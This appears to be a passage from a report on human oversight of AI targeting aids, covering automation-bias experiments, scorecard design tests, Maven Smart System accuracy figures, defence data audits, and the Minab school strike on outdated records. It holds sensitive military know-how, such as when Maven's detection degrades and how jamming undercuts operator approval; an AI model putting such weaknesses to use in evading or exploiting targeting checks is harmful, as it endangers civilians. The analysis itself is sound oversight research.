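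In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at wrong advice separately. They repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the 2022 survey who had also attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after any advice | 23% | 14% |
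| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were clearly harder to mislead. The gap is probably larger than it looks, because wrong advice can change only an answer that was already right. If both groups were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, wrong advice led roughly 35% of the public and 11% of the cadets to abandon a right answer. But the public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would give with two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, though a few practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

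The paper also reports that both groups rejected right advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds. This finding is weaker because the 45% seems to include people who agreed with the advice from the start and had nothing to change. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but its count of 516 rounds for the cadets is about what one would expect without that filter (524). Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

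These participants could compare the advice with the aircraft in front of them, which an operator looking at a symbol on a map often cannot do. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds from their analysis of wrong advice. This exclusion makes sense for measuring automation bias, since checking would not have helped, but those rounds most resemble approving a target without seeing the data.

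### The scorecard approach

Some designers try to give users more of what they need to judge a system. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) rates a system on nine criteria taken from US standards for intelligence analysis, including the quality of its sources, how it expresses uncertainty, whether it separates evidence from assumptions, and whether it offers alternatives. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turns the scorecard into a design method. The design team chooses a target rating for each criterion, designs features to reach it, has outsiders rate mock-ups, and then tests working prototypes with users.

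In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023), Salehi, Ba and colleagues tested full and basic versions of two systems built around the scorecard. Using Facewise, 146 US airport security officers judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The full version added the AI's confidence, a check of whether the identity document had expired, and a page of details about the system. Using READIT, 23 analysts from the Department of Homeland Security searched fictional news reports for a terrorist plot. The full version let them open the original documents behind each summary and read about the data and methods.

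| | Officers, full | Officers, basic | Analysts, full | Analysts, basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard rating, from 9 to 36 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| General trust, on a seven-point scale | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | Report score 2.82 | Report score 3.33 |

The full versions got significantly better scorecard ratings, and the officers trusted their full version significantly more. The analysts' general trust did not differ significantly between versions, although they rated the full version higher for purpose and credibility. Neither group performed significantly better with the full version. The officers' results are consistent with a benefit of anywhere from zero to about four percentage points. With only 11 analysts in one group and 12 in the other, the analysts' results cannot rule out a large effect in either direction.

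The questionnaire may also have influenced the ratings. With each criterion, it described the feature that was supposed to meet that criterion, so a good rating may partly show that participants had read the description.

In Facewise, the algorithm alone was right on about 60% of the difficult pairs and more than 95% of the easy ones, and each kind made up half of the test. An officer who accepted every recommendation would therefore have scored roughly 78%, about the same as the officers did with either version. If the officers corrected any of the algorithm's errors, they made about as many of their own. Officers with the full version took longer, 13.3 seconds per pair compared with 11.3.

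READIT tested bad data even less directly. An earlier mock-up had an alert that told users when the underlying data had problems and suggested another summary. Cohen and colleagues showed this version to 17 people recruited online, but only in a video. They do not list the alert among the features of the prototype that the analysts used. The analysts' documents contained false leads that formed plausible stories, but the documents came from a competition dataset of known quality. The experiment therefore cannot show whether source information helps analysts spot a corrupted document. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that higher scorecard and trust ratings need not mean better performance.

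### Ways of showing how far to trust data

These experiments most strongly support showing a changing confidence figure, which improved both pilots' beliefs and their flying. But a single figure hides which source is weak. A screen that shows "launcher, 0.85" could instead show that the camera is 95% confident, that the radar detected nothing, and that nobody has checked the target file for six years. The operator would then know to question the file and ask about the radar. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to readjust their trust when a system's advice conflicts with other sources, and an operator cannot do that if fusion has already removed the conflict. Separate figures take longer to read, though, and neither the icing experiments nor the scorecard tests compared them with a combined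 one.

Labels for age and provenance are easy to add if the database keeps the information. The aircraft experiments give some idea of how people would use them, because the label "extensively tested" described the source of the advice. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice with this label as after advice from a source still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on tested sources would be sensible outside the laboratory, but in the experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right. The result therefore shows that a label can change reliance even when it is uninformative. The matched public sample hardly responded to the label, and in the nine-country survey it made less difference to people who distrusted AI in general.

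Readers of intelligence grades tend to treat "cannot be judged" as a middling grade, and operators might similarly assume that data with an empty age field is moderately old. A missing label should therefore be replaced with explicit wording, such as "Age unknown: do not use for aiming", which would be harder to misread.

Explanations of how a model reached its answer have a poorer record. Cohen and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made a system seem more trustworthy without much improving people's decisions. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation can also describe the model's reasoning accurately when the model's answer is wrong. If the model matched a building to an entry in an outdated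 file, "matches known barracks" is an accurate account of its reasoning, but the building may no longer be a barracks. Romeo and Conti found that designs that got people to verify the output independently reduced automation bias the most.

### Two checks that read the same record

Suppose 100 proposals contain errors. Tested separately, a software check and an officer each catch 90 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the officer catches nine of the ten errors that the software missed, and one gets through.

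Now suppose both compare each proposal with the same target file, and the ten errors that each misses are the ones where the file itself is out of date. The officer opens the file, sees that it agrees with the proposal and approves. All ten errors get through, although each check still catches 90% when tested alone. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(officer misses, given that the software missed)

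With unrelated misses, this is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With the shared file, it is 0.1 × 1 = 10%.

Partial overlap is nearly as harmful. If the file causes only half of each check's ten misses, those five errors always get past both checks, and the other 95 add about 0.3 on average. About five errors get through, instead of the one expected with independent checks, and a third approver who reads the same file would still miss all five. A weaker check that uses separate evidence helps more. If somebody compares the proposals with a recent satellite picture and catches only 60% of errors, the ten that got through in the worst case fall to four. In a case like the Minab strike, further approvals help only if somebody checks evidence outside the record.

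### Whether approval becomes a rubber stamp

Critics of keeping a human in the loop argue that approval under time pressure becomes a formality. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019), Feldman, Dant and Massey describe how this might happen. Each uneventful use adds a little trust, until people hand responsibility to the system and turn their attention elsewhere. Success also creates pressure to automate more, so people move from deciding to supervising, and finally to just holding a switch that can stop the system. This argument is based on accidents and earlier research rather than an experiment, but it fits the way armed forces justify these systems. According to the UK Government note, operational data arrive too fast and in too great a quantity for people to make effective decisions unaided. If so, people can hardly recheck all the data behind the machine's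 proposals either.

Staff cuts can have the same effect, because they leave fewer people who might notice that something is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army corps that used the Maven system with 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000.

An officer who received 80 proposals an hour would have 45 seconds for each. If it took three minutes to open the underlying record and compare it with a recent picture, the officer could properly check 20 of the 80. If four of the 80 were bad and the officer chose which to check at random, on average one of the four would get a proper check.

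Some argue that training, better interfaces and time to check can make human approval meaningful again. The best evidence for training comes from the West Point cadets, who followed wrong advice less often than the public did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and military decisions may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI, were more likely to study science or engineering, and took the test three years after the public did. An experiment that trained a randomly chosen half of a group would be much more convincing.

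The strongest evidence on interfaces comes from the changing confidence display. Another common technique is to make people record their own answer before they see the machine's. Salehi and colleagues used this technique in both versions of Facewise because their earlier work had found that it improved accuracy. The technique requires the operator to have something to judge, such as the original picture. An interface can also help operators decide where to spend limited time. If the system marks the 20 proposals with the oldest records and these include three of the four bad ones, the officer with 80 proposals checks three bad ones instead of one.

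There is little evidence on the effect of time pressure itself. In the nine-country survey, people switched to the AI's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and more hidden features, so the increase cannot be attributed to time limits alone.

The critics seem right about operators who see only the system's output and the record that produced it, because more time would just let them read the same record more carefully. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), an opinion piece from a British AI security programme, argues similarly that oversight "can't catch what it can't see". It recommends testing the systems under realistic stress and making them more robust, with human approval as one safeguard among several. The reply to the critics is persuasive where operators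 have separate evidence and a few minutes to look at it.

Operators who approve a system's output without checking it are not always at fault. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation's procedures may require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows those procedures is not showing automation bias, and training that operator would not fix the problem.

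### What students and low-stakes tasks leave open

Many experiments use whoever is easiest to recruit. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), for example, tested 91 college students with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Soldiers are harder to recruit, and *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a study of when infantry fire on their own side, tested twelve of them.

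Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military staff because there was no reason to expect a difference on this task. Cadets in a later experiment followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, which suggests there is a difference. But cadets also lack the experience of working operators. Years of practice could make an officer better at spotting a strange report, or more used to a system that has never failed.

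Real stakes are also difficult to reproduce in an experiment. The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for completing a survey of about 12 minutes. Salehi and colleagues told their participants that a previous employee had failed at the task and been demoted, which may have added some pressure, but nobody could die from a wrong answer. Fear might make people check more carefully, or it might make them approve faster when the system warns of an incoming attack.

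The aircraft experiments also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an operator might never learn about a launcher that the model missed, or might approve a strike because no warning appeared about civilians nearby.

Results for language-model aids may soon be outdated. READIT's summaries came from older language models, and the researchers improved them by hand. Current models write more fluently and can answer follow-up questions. These abilities could help analysts find a weak source, but they could also make a false summary more persuasive.

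These tests perhaps differ most from real use in how often the advice is wrong. In the aircraft experiments it was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets' rate of 8.3% may therefore underestimate the rate for a system that gets one proposal in a hundred wrong.

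A realistic experiment needs many officers because errors are rare. Suppose researchers want to know whether a label showing each record's age raises the share of outdated records that officers catch from 20% to 40%. They need about 80 outdated records in each group to detect that difference reliably. If an officer reviews 200 proposals in a shift and two of them rely on outdated records, the experiment needs 40 officers with the label and 40 without, each working a full shift.

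## Records, audits and interviews from organisations

An armed force that already uses a decision support system could count from its own files how many proposals relied on outdated records and how many of those its officers caught, but none has published such a count. Outsiders have to rely on a few accuracy figures, some government audits, officials' speeches, a journalist's book and interviews with engineers, many of whom work on cars. Most of the military evidence concerns the United States, especially its Maven Smart System.

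### What Maven merges and what its user does

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The core of the project was object detection, as SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026) recounts. The Maven Smart System, which came later, is a map on which Palantir's software shows those detections together with other data. The fullest public description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

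The map combines drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents with information about friendly forces and civilian populations. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, took in 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran the project, says that before such software existed, people spent about 97% of their time assembling the data and 3% analysing it.

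Collecting data by hand was slow, but someone looked at each source. Nobody can watch 179 feeds, and at least one will usually be faulty. If each feed worked properly 99% of the time and they failed independently, all 179 would be working only 17% of the time.

The system applies several kinds of model to these data. Computer-vision models find objects in pictures and draw a yellow box around each. A ranking algorithm proposes which aircraft or other weapon to send. Large language models look for patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can also have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. A wrong detection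 can therefore affect patterns, rankings and proposed courses of action before anyone questions it.

The user can validate the labels, select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result in one program. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and at each transfer they could introduce errors or notice existing ones.

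Maven now takes in data collected for purposes other than targeting. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is adding logistics, readiness, supply and budget data. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). CSIS's figure of roughly 80,000 users is an extrapolation from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

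### What the accuracy figures measure

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which Air Force Times also carried, attributes these figures to Pentagon data in a Bloomberg report. They describe models from at least two years ago, so they don't measure what Maven can do now.

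Taken literally, 60% means that the model correctly named 60 of every 100 objects in some test. That figure doesn't count false detections, such as boxes the model draws around rocks and trees. Maven was still producing ten wrong detections per square kilometre assessed long after the US had started using it to help Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a magazine review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Suppose it searches 100 square kilometres that contain 50 enemy vehicles. At 60%, it finds 30 of them and makes 1,000 false detections, so about 3% of its detections are right. An analyst who spent 15 seconds on each detection would need more than four hours to check them all.

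The comparison with analysts also leaves out speed. In one case from Manson's book, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. Maven took less than a second with the same video. This fits the Modern War Institute's (2026) judgement that algorithms can process more than people can but are not necessarily more accurate.

For a system with a human in the loop, the useful figure is the combined accuracy of the model and the analyst, which neither the 60% nor the 84% gives alone. Suppose 60 of 100 labels are right, and an analyst judges each label correctly 84% of the time. The analyst accepts about 50 of the right labels and 6 of the wrong ones, so about 89% of the accepted labels are right. This estimate is optimistic because snow that confuses the model also makes the analyst's job harder. It also assumes that the analyst checks each label.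 If the analyst accepts every label, only 60% of the accepted labels are right. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts from the book that one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Other results from Manson's book are just as hard to compare:

| Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of the detections were wrong |
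| Models moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines | Success fell from 70% to 30% |
| Published in 2024, overall | About 60% right, against 84% for analysts |
| Published in 2024, bad conditions | Less than 30% right |
| Ukraine | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre |

These rows measure different things, so they don't show a trend. The drop in the Philippines is the most informative, because the model stayed the same while the landscape behind people changed from dusty yellow ground to green jungle. Radar networks similarly lose accuracy in new scenes in laboratory tests. In Ukraine, the algorithms also performed poorly with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets.

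A separate Air Force experiment from 2021 shows that distribution shift can make a model overconfident. Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One that a targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90%. He blamed the training data. An operator who relied on that score would have expected only about one error in ten.

Even perfect recognition would not be enough to determine whether something is a lawful target, because a model can correctly recognise a building without identifying who uses it. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, told Defense One (2025) that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of data.

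No comparable official figure seems to have come out since 2024. NGA's own page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, claims "high accuracy". CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts". That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

The NGA has begun to accredit computer-vision models, starting with a pilot programme described in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). By the following year it had a standard form for describing each model and had accredited two, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that companies can now put their models through a 90-day process. An accreditation is most useful if it states the conditions it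 covers, and a model that scored 70% over Afghanistan should be accredited again before anyone uses it over jungle.

### Camouflage and lost links in Ukraine

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives where the targets are in the open. This is one developer's estimate rather than a measured rate, but because he sells such drones, he has little reason to understate what they can do.

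His company and the other Ukrainian drone makers in the article leave the final decision to strike to an operator, which requires a working link to the drone. If jamming cuts the link, the drone must either abandon the strike or finish it without the operator's approval, using only its own sensors and software. The enemy can therefore use jamming to stop some strikes by a force that requires approval for every one, and that force will be under pressure to relax the rule when its data are worst.

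### Whether defence data are fit for machine learning

The people who train models do not always receive the data they need. When Maven's staff wanted a model that could find submarines, they learned that the hard drives on the navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. They eventually got the data, despite some resistance from the navy. Labelling the data also takes time. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, or 83 hours of work at 30 seconds an image. SCSP adds that imagery analysts kept improving their craft, but that nobody made a parallel effort to turn it into models and shared data definitions.

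The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found problems with sharing too. In April 2025 it examined the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and commanders of all the services. Maven is now a core part of that plan. According to CSIS's summary of the audit, the Pentagon had no framework to guide the plan and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. The auditors also found duplicated work, restrictive data rules and little awareness of lessons from earlier experiments. Restrictive rules reduce the risk of leaks, but they can also keep operators from seeing data they need.

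In a later review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, GAO recommended that the Defense Department require officials to systematically collect lessons from such purchases, and the department agreed. Until that requirement is in place, one office can buy a badly labelled dataset without learning that another office already had the same problem.

Six Army captains checked 4,097 maintenance records for one fleet of bulldozers, containing 196,516 entries, against the machines themselves. More than 82% of the entries were useless, and roughly 62% of the bulldozers had impossible readings, such as odometer values that went down over time. The Army published the captains' article in its logistics magazine, and the newsletter *The Honesty Premium* summarises it.

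The count of impossible readings probably understates the errors, because a simple software rule can catch an odometer reading lower than the previous one but not a plausible number that a mechanic guessed. Records from one fleet of bulldozers are weak evidence about the quality of target files, which different people maintain for a different purpose. But maintenance records affect the readiness data that Maven is beginning to absorb, and a commander who sees "32 of 40 available" on the same map as the enemy's positions may not suspect that the availability figure is much less reliable than the positions.

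The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that "Data is everything". The report praises the services' efforts to manage data, but mostly for how they could help testing in future. It also says that surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, which makes it harder to tell whether operators are still checking the system's output.

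The report's list of department-wide programmes includes an older command system, the Global Command and Control System, but not Maven. Maven's absence is weak evidence about how well anyone has tested it, because the report covers fiscal 2025 and the Pentagon only decided in March 2026 to make Maven a formal acquisition programme. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has said his office tests its algorithms diligently, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

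GAO found in December 2025 that the Department of Defense's testing policies did not fully match good practice, which includes involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback throughout (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). The department has issued guidance specific to AI, including the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), but its testing office still describes the necessary methods and tools as emerging (*Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*).

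### Interviews with engineers

Audits can show that data are bad but rarely explain how competent people let that happen. The interviews that Gopinath and colleagues published in September 2026 are more useful for explaining this. Between April and June, they interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations for 45 to 60 minutes each. Nine of the 16 worked on AI for cars and other safety-critical uses, and the rest came from telecoms, industrial automation, data services and similar fields. The researchers grouped the responses into six themes.

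The most important theme for defence is ownership. Each team could vouch for its own sensor, model or check, but usually nobody was responsible for the whole chain from the data to the decision. When a car did something wrong, engineers could not easily tell whether the pixels, the training data or the model had caused it. One participant said that "any data without lineage is not trustable", a standard that most military databases could not meet.

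Checking labels was also difficult. An engineer described lane markings that annotators had put in the wrong place in laser scans. A script could not detect the error, and there were too many scans for people to check. The team therefore trained a model on all the labels, looked for examples where the model disagreed strongly with the label, and sent those back for correction. This works for scattered mistakes but not for consistent ones, such as the swapped tank labels in the radar experiment.

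A crash analyst said that a car's recording equipment often doesn't survive the worst crashes, so a team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack data on the tenth of crashes that accounts for 95% of fatal accidents. Armed forces should expect the same bias in their own data. A drone that the enemy shoots down may never send its last pictures, so a training set built from returned footage will contain too few examples of whatever shot it down.

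Three participants also discussed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps and keep notes for later use. In one case, a coding agent behaved strangely until engineers cleared its corrupted notes. The fault was not in any source dataset. Maven now offers its users a tool for building assistants, so someone should be responsible for what those assistants store. Three people are too few to show how common the problem is, and Gopinath and colleagues treat the theme as only emerging.

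### The review of 27 studies

Gopinath and colleagues' November 2026 review covers software embedded in physical systems, such as vehicles and industrial machines. They started with 693 papers from January 2020 to February 2026, read 32 in full and kept 27, rating 10 as high quality and 17 as moderate. From the 27 papers they listed 16 concerns about data, five about its source and eleven about its content.

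The studies cover these concerns unevenly. Fourteen of the 27 deal with noise and wrong values, and ten with unfamiliar inputs. Only five deal with the age of data and three with the quality of labels, although old records and wrong labels are among the faults that a military operator is least able to see. The methods are also uneven, with eleven studies monitoring a system while it runs, three protecting the training data or model updates from corruption, and one trying to deliver fresher data. No study covers a system from its first requirements to its use.

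One simulation in the review shows why that gap matters. As sensors on an aircraft's hydraulic system drifted, models that kept learning from them detected 78.3% of the faults instead of 91.1%. Removing the bad contributions from the model restored much of the lost performance, but such methods can help only after someone has discovered the harm.

An operator was warned that something was wrong with the data in only one of the 27 studies. None tested how operators responded to such a warning, so no study connects the laboratory detectors to the experiments on people.

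How far these findings apply to defence is debatable. The technical chain is similar, with sensors, labels, a model and a decision that may be urgent. Fragmented ownership is probably worse in armed forces, because secrecy rules separate teams that could talk informally in a car company. But a carmaker can film the same road again, and no enemy is trying to fool its cameras. None of the nine organisations was a defence organisation, so the interviews cannot show how people handle a source that may be deceptive.

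The review and the interview study also have the same three authors, and in both the first author did the coding alone. Their shared conclusion that nobody manages the whole chain should therefore count for less than two independent findings. The review's search terms required some mention of trust, so it may have missed work on old or mislabelled data that doesn't use the word.

### What the rules require

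Since 2020, the Pentagon has aimed to make its data visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. Its data and AI strategy of November 2023, which GAO accepted as fulfilling an earlier recommendation, kept these goals. The goals do not include thresholds, such as how old a target record can be before it stops being trustworthy.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth added orders on access to data and a requirement to field new AI models within 30 days of their release (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). Better access would help with problems like the wiped hard drives. A new board can waive testing requirements that are not set by law, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They consider the removal of many old barriers overdue, but they object to the lack of clarity about who checks the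 systems. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but did not name an office to do the work or direct money to it.

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI whose first part dates from November 2024. It covers a system throughout its life and makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their part of the ministry. This gives auditors someone to question, though it doesn't guarantee good data.

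In May 2025, the European Defence Agency's working group proposed a ten-level process, from first principles to monitoring in use. Under this process, developers would use different data as a project matures. Early experiments need a representative sample, which may be synthetic. Later ones can use public benchmarks or simulated data, and then fixed subsets that serve as standard tests. Reviewers examine each level before the project moves on. Researchers and technical military staff take part in early reviews, and engineers later check that the team has tracked its dataset versions. The process is a set of examples for developers, and no ministry has to follow it. The working group criticises developers for typically training and testing on a few curated datasets, without safeguards for future conditions.

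The international standard on data quality for analytics and machine learning is ISO/IEC 5259. Four parts, published in 2024, cover terms, measures, management requirements and processes, including labelling. A fifth, on governance, followed in 2025. ISO normally reviews a standard after five years, so these editions should still be current. Under the management part, an organisation must keep improving its data quality, which implies repeated checks, but it can choose the measures and limits that suit its purpose. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes it mandatory. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on data governance and human oversight, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

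How often staff check data can matter as much as how strictly they check it. Suppose 2% of the sites in a target database change use each year, and staff review every record once in five years. Even if each review is perfect, about 5% of the records will be out of date at any moment, or 500 in a database of 10,000. Yearly reviews would lower that to about 100. A rule that requires good data only at the time of approval would not reduce either number.

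### What secrecy and self-reports hide

Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Manson relied on hundreds of interviews instead, but Kraus suggests that readers may wonder whether her sources sometimes gave her a selective account. Many of the embarrassing stories that insiders tell, such as the software labelling clouds as flying school buses, come from the project's first years and end well.

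Officials are more willing to talk about volume than about mistakes. Breaking Defense reports that Maven supported strikes on 13,000 Iranian targets in 38 days and processed up to 20 billion tokens in a day, but that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what Maven did in Iran. In May it was still unclear whether AI had any part in the strike on the school in Minab. The productivity figures also count targets and staff, not mistakes. If 1% of the target records were wrong, the campaign relied on about 130 bad records, or 13 if the rate was 0.1%. The Pentagon has published nothing that would help an outsider judge which rate is closer to the truth.

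Missing announcements are hard to interpret. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had said nothing about their status by mid-August. The projects may have failed, or they may just be late.

Selection bias can also make data quality look worse than it is. A unit with tidy records would have had less to publish than the captains who counted bulldozer records and found them to be bad. Engineers who agree to an interview about data quality probably have more complaints than those who don't.

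Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy that knew how Maven's accuracy varied with the weather could act on days when the system was least accurate. The typical age of the records behind approved targets, or the share of proposals that officers reject, would help an enemy much less. Auditors with security clearances could collect both figures without publishing them.

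## Case reports of decisions made on bad data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Minab'daki Okula Yapılan Saldırı Tarihi Değiştirdi* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that the US military preliminarily attributed the strike to outdated intelligence about a nearby Revolutionary Guard facility. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so nearly everything known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

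### How the school stayed on the target list

The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, dates the fence between the building and the base to between 2013 and 2016. Later satellite pictures show that the nearby watchtowers were gone. The building had three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and notes that a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school's exact opening date is unclear.

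The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still had the building coded as a military target when it passed its data to Central Command. According to the Times, one reason nobody had corrected the entry is that the DIA had long given Iran's navy, which became a top target in this war, less attention than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

One analyst did notice the change and flagged it in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The analyst used a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complains that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military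 target" despite the analyst's concern.

The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The problem extends beyond Iran. Some of the target data that US forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old.

According to The Decoder, The New York Times also reported that the imagery used for the Minab target was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the play area were already there. If the figure is right, the old imagery already contradicted the label, and newer imagery would have helped mainly by prompting someone to look again.

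In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the database that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, and Σγούρδου (2026) in HuffPost Greece both relay CNN's account, so they count as one source. If CNN is right, labelling records with their age would not have been enough to stop this strike.

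How careless it was to bypass the warnings depends partly on how many records carried one, which none of these accounts reports. If 700 of the first 1,000 targets had a warning that somebody needed to vet the record again, the warning would hardly have distinguished the school from the other targets, and vetting all 700 again in two days might have been impossible. If only 20 had one, ignoring them would be much harder to excuse.

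Officers at Central Command used the DIA's data to create the coordinates for the strike. When the data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. As of March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done this, or whether the DIA had newer information that it failed to send.

The school would have gone through other reviews too. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance. Military lawyers examine the target list, and reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally request a computer-vision comparison of older and newer satellite pictures. But a reviewer who sees only the current picture and the old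 record has little reason to suspect an anomaly, and without that suspicion nobody would request the comparison that could reveal one.

Another step, target vetting, is optional and checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

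The missile was a Tomahawk, according to the preliminary inquiry. It hit the school at about the same time as other missiles hit the base next door, and US forces attacked the base again within about two hours.

### The death toll and the unpublished investigation

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165, while Iranian officials said at least 175. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT. The number of children is therefore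 less certain than the total. The lower totals come mostly from the autumn, so they may reflect better identification of the dead, but these reports do not include the counting methods.

An official told the Associated Press, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Within two weeks, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation.

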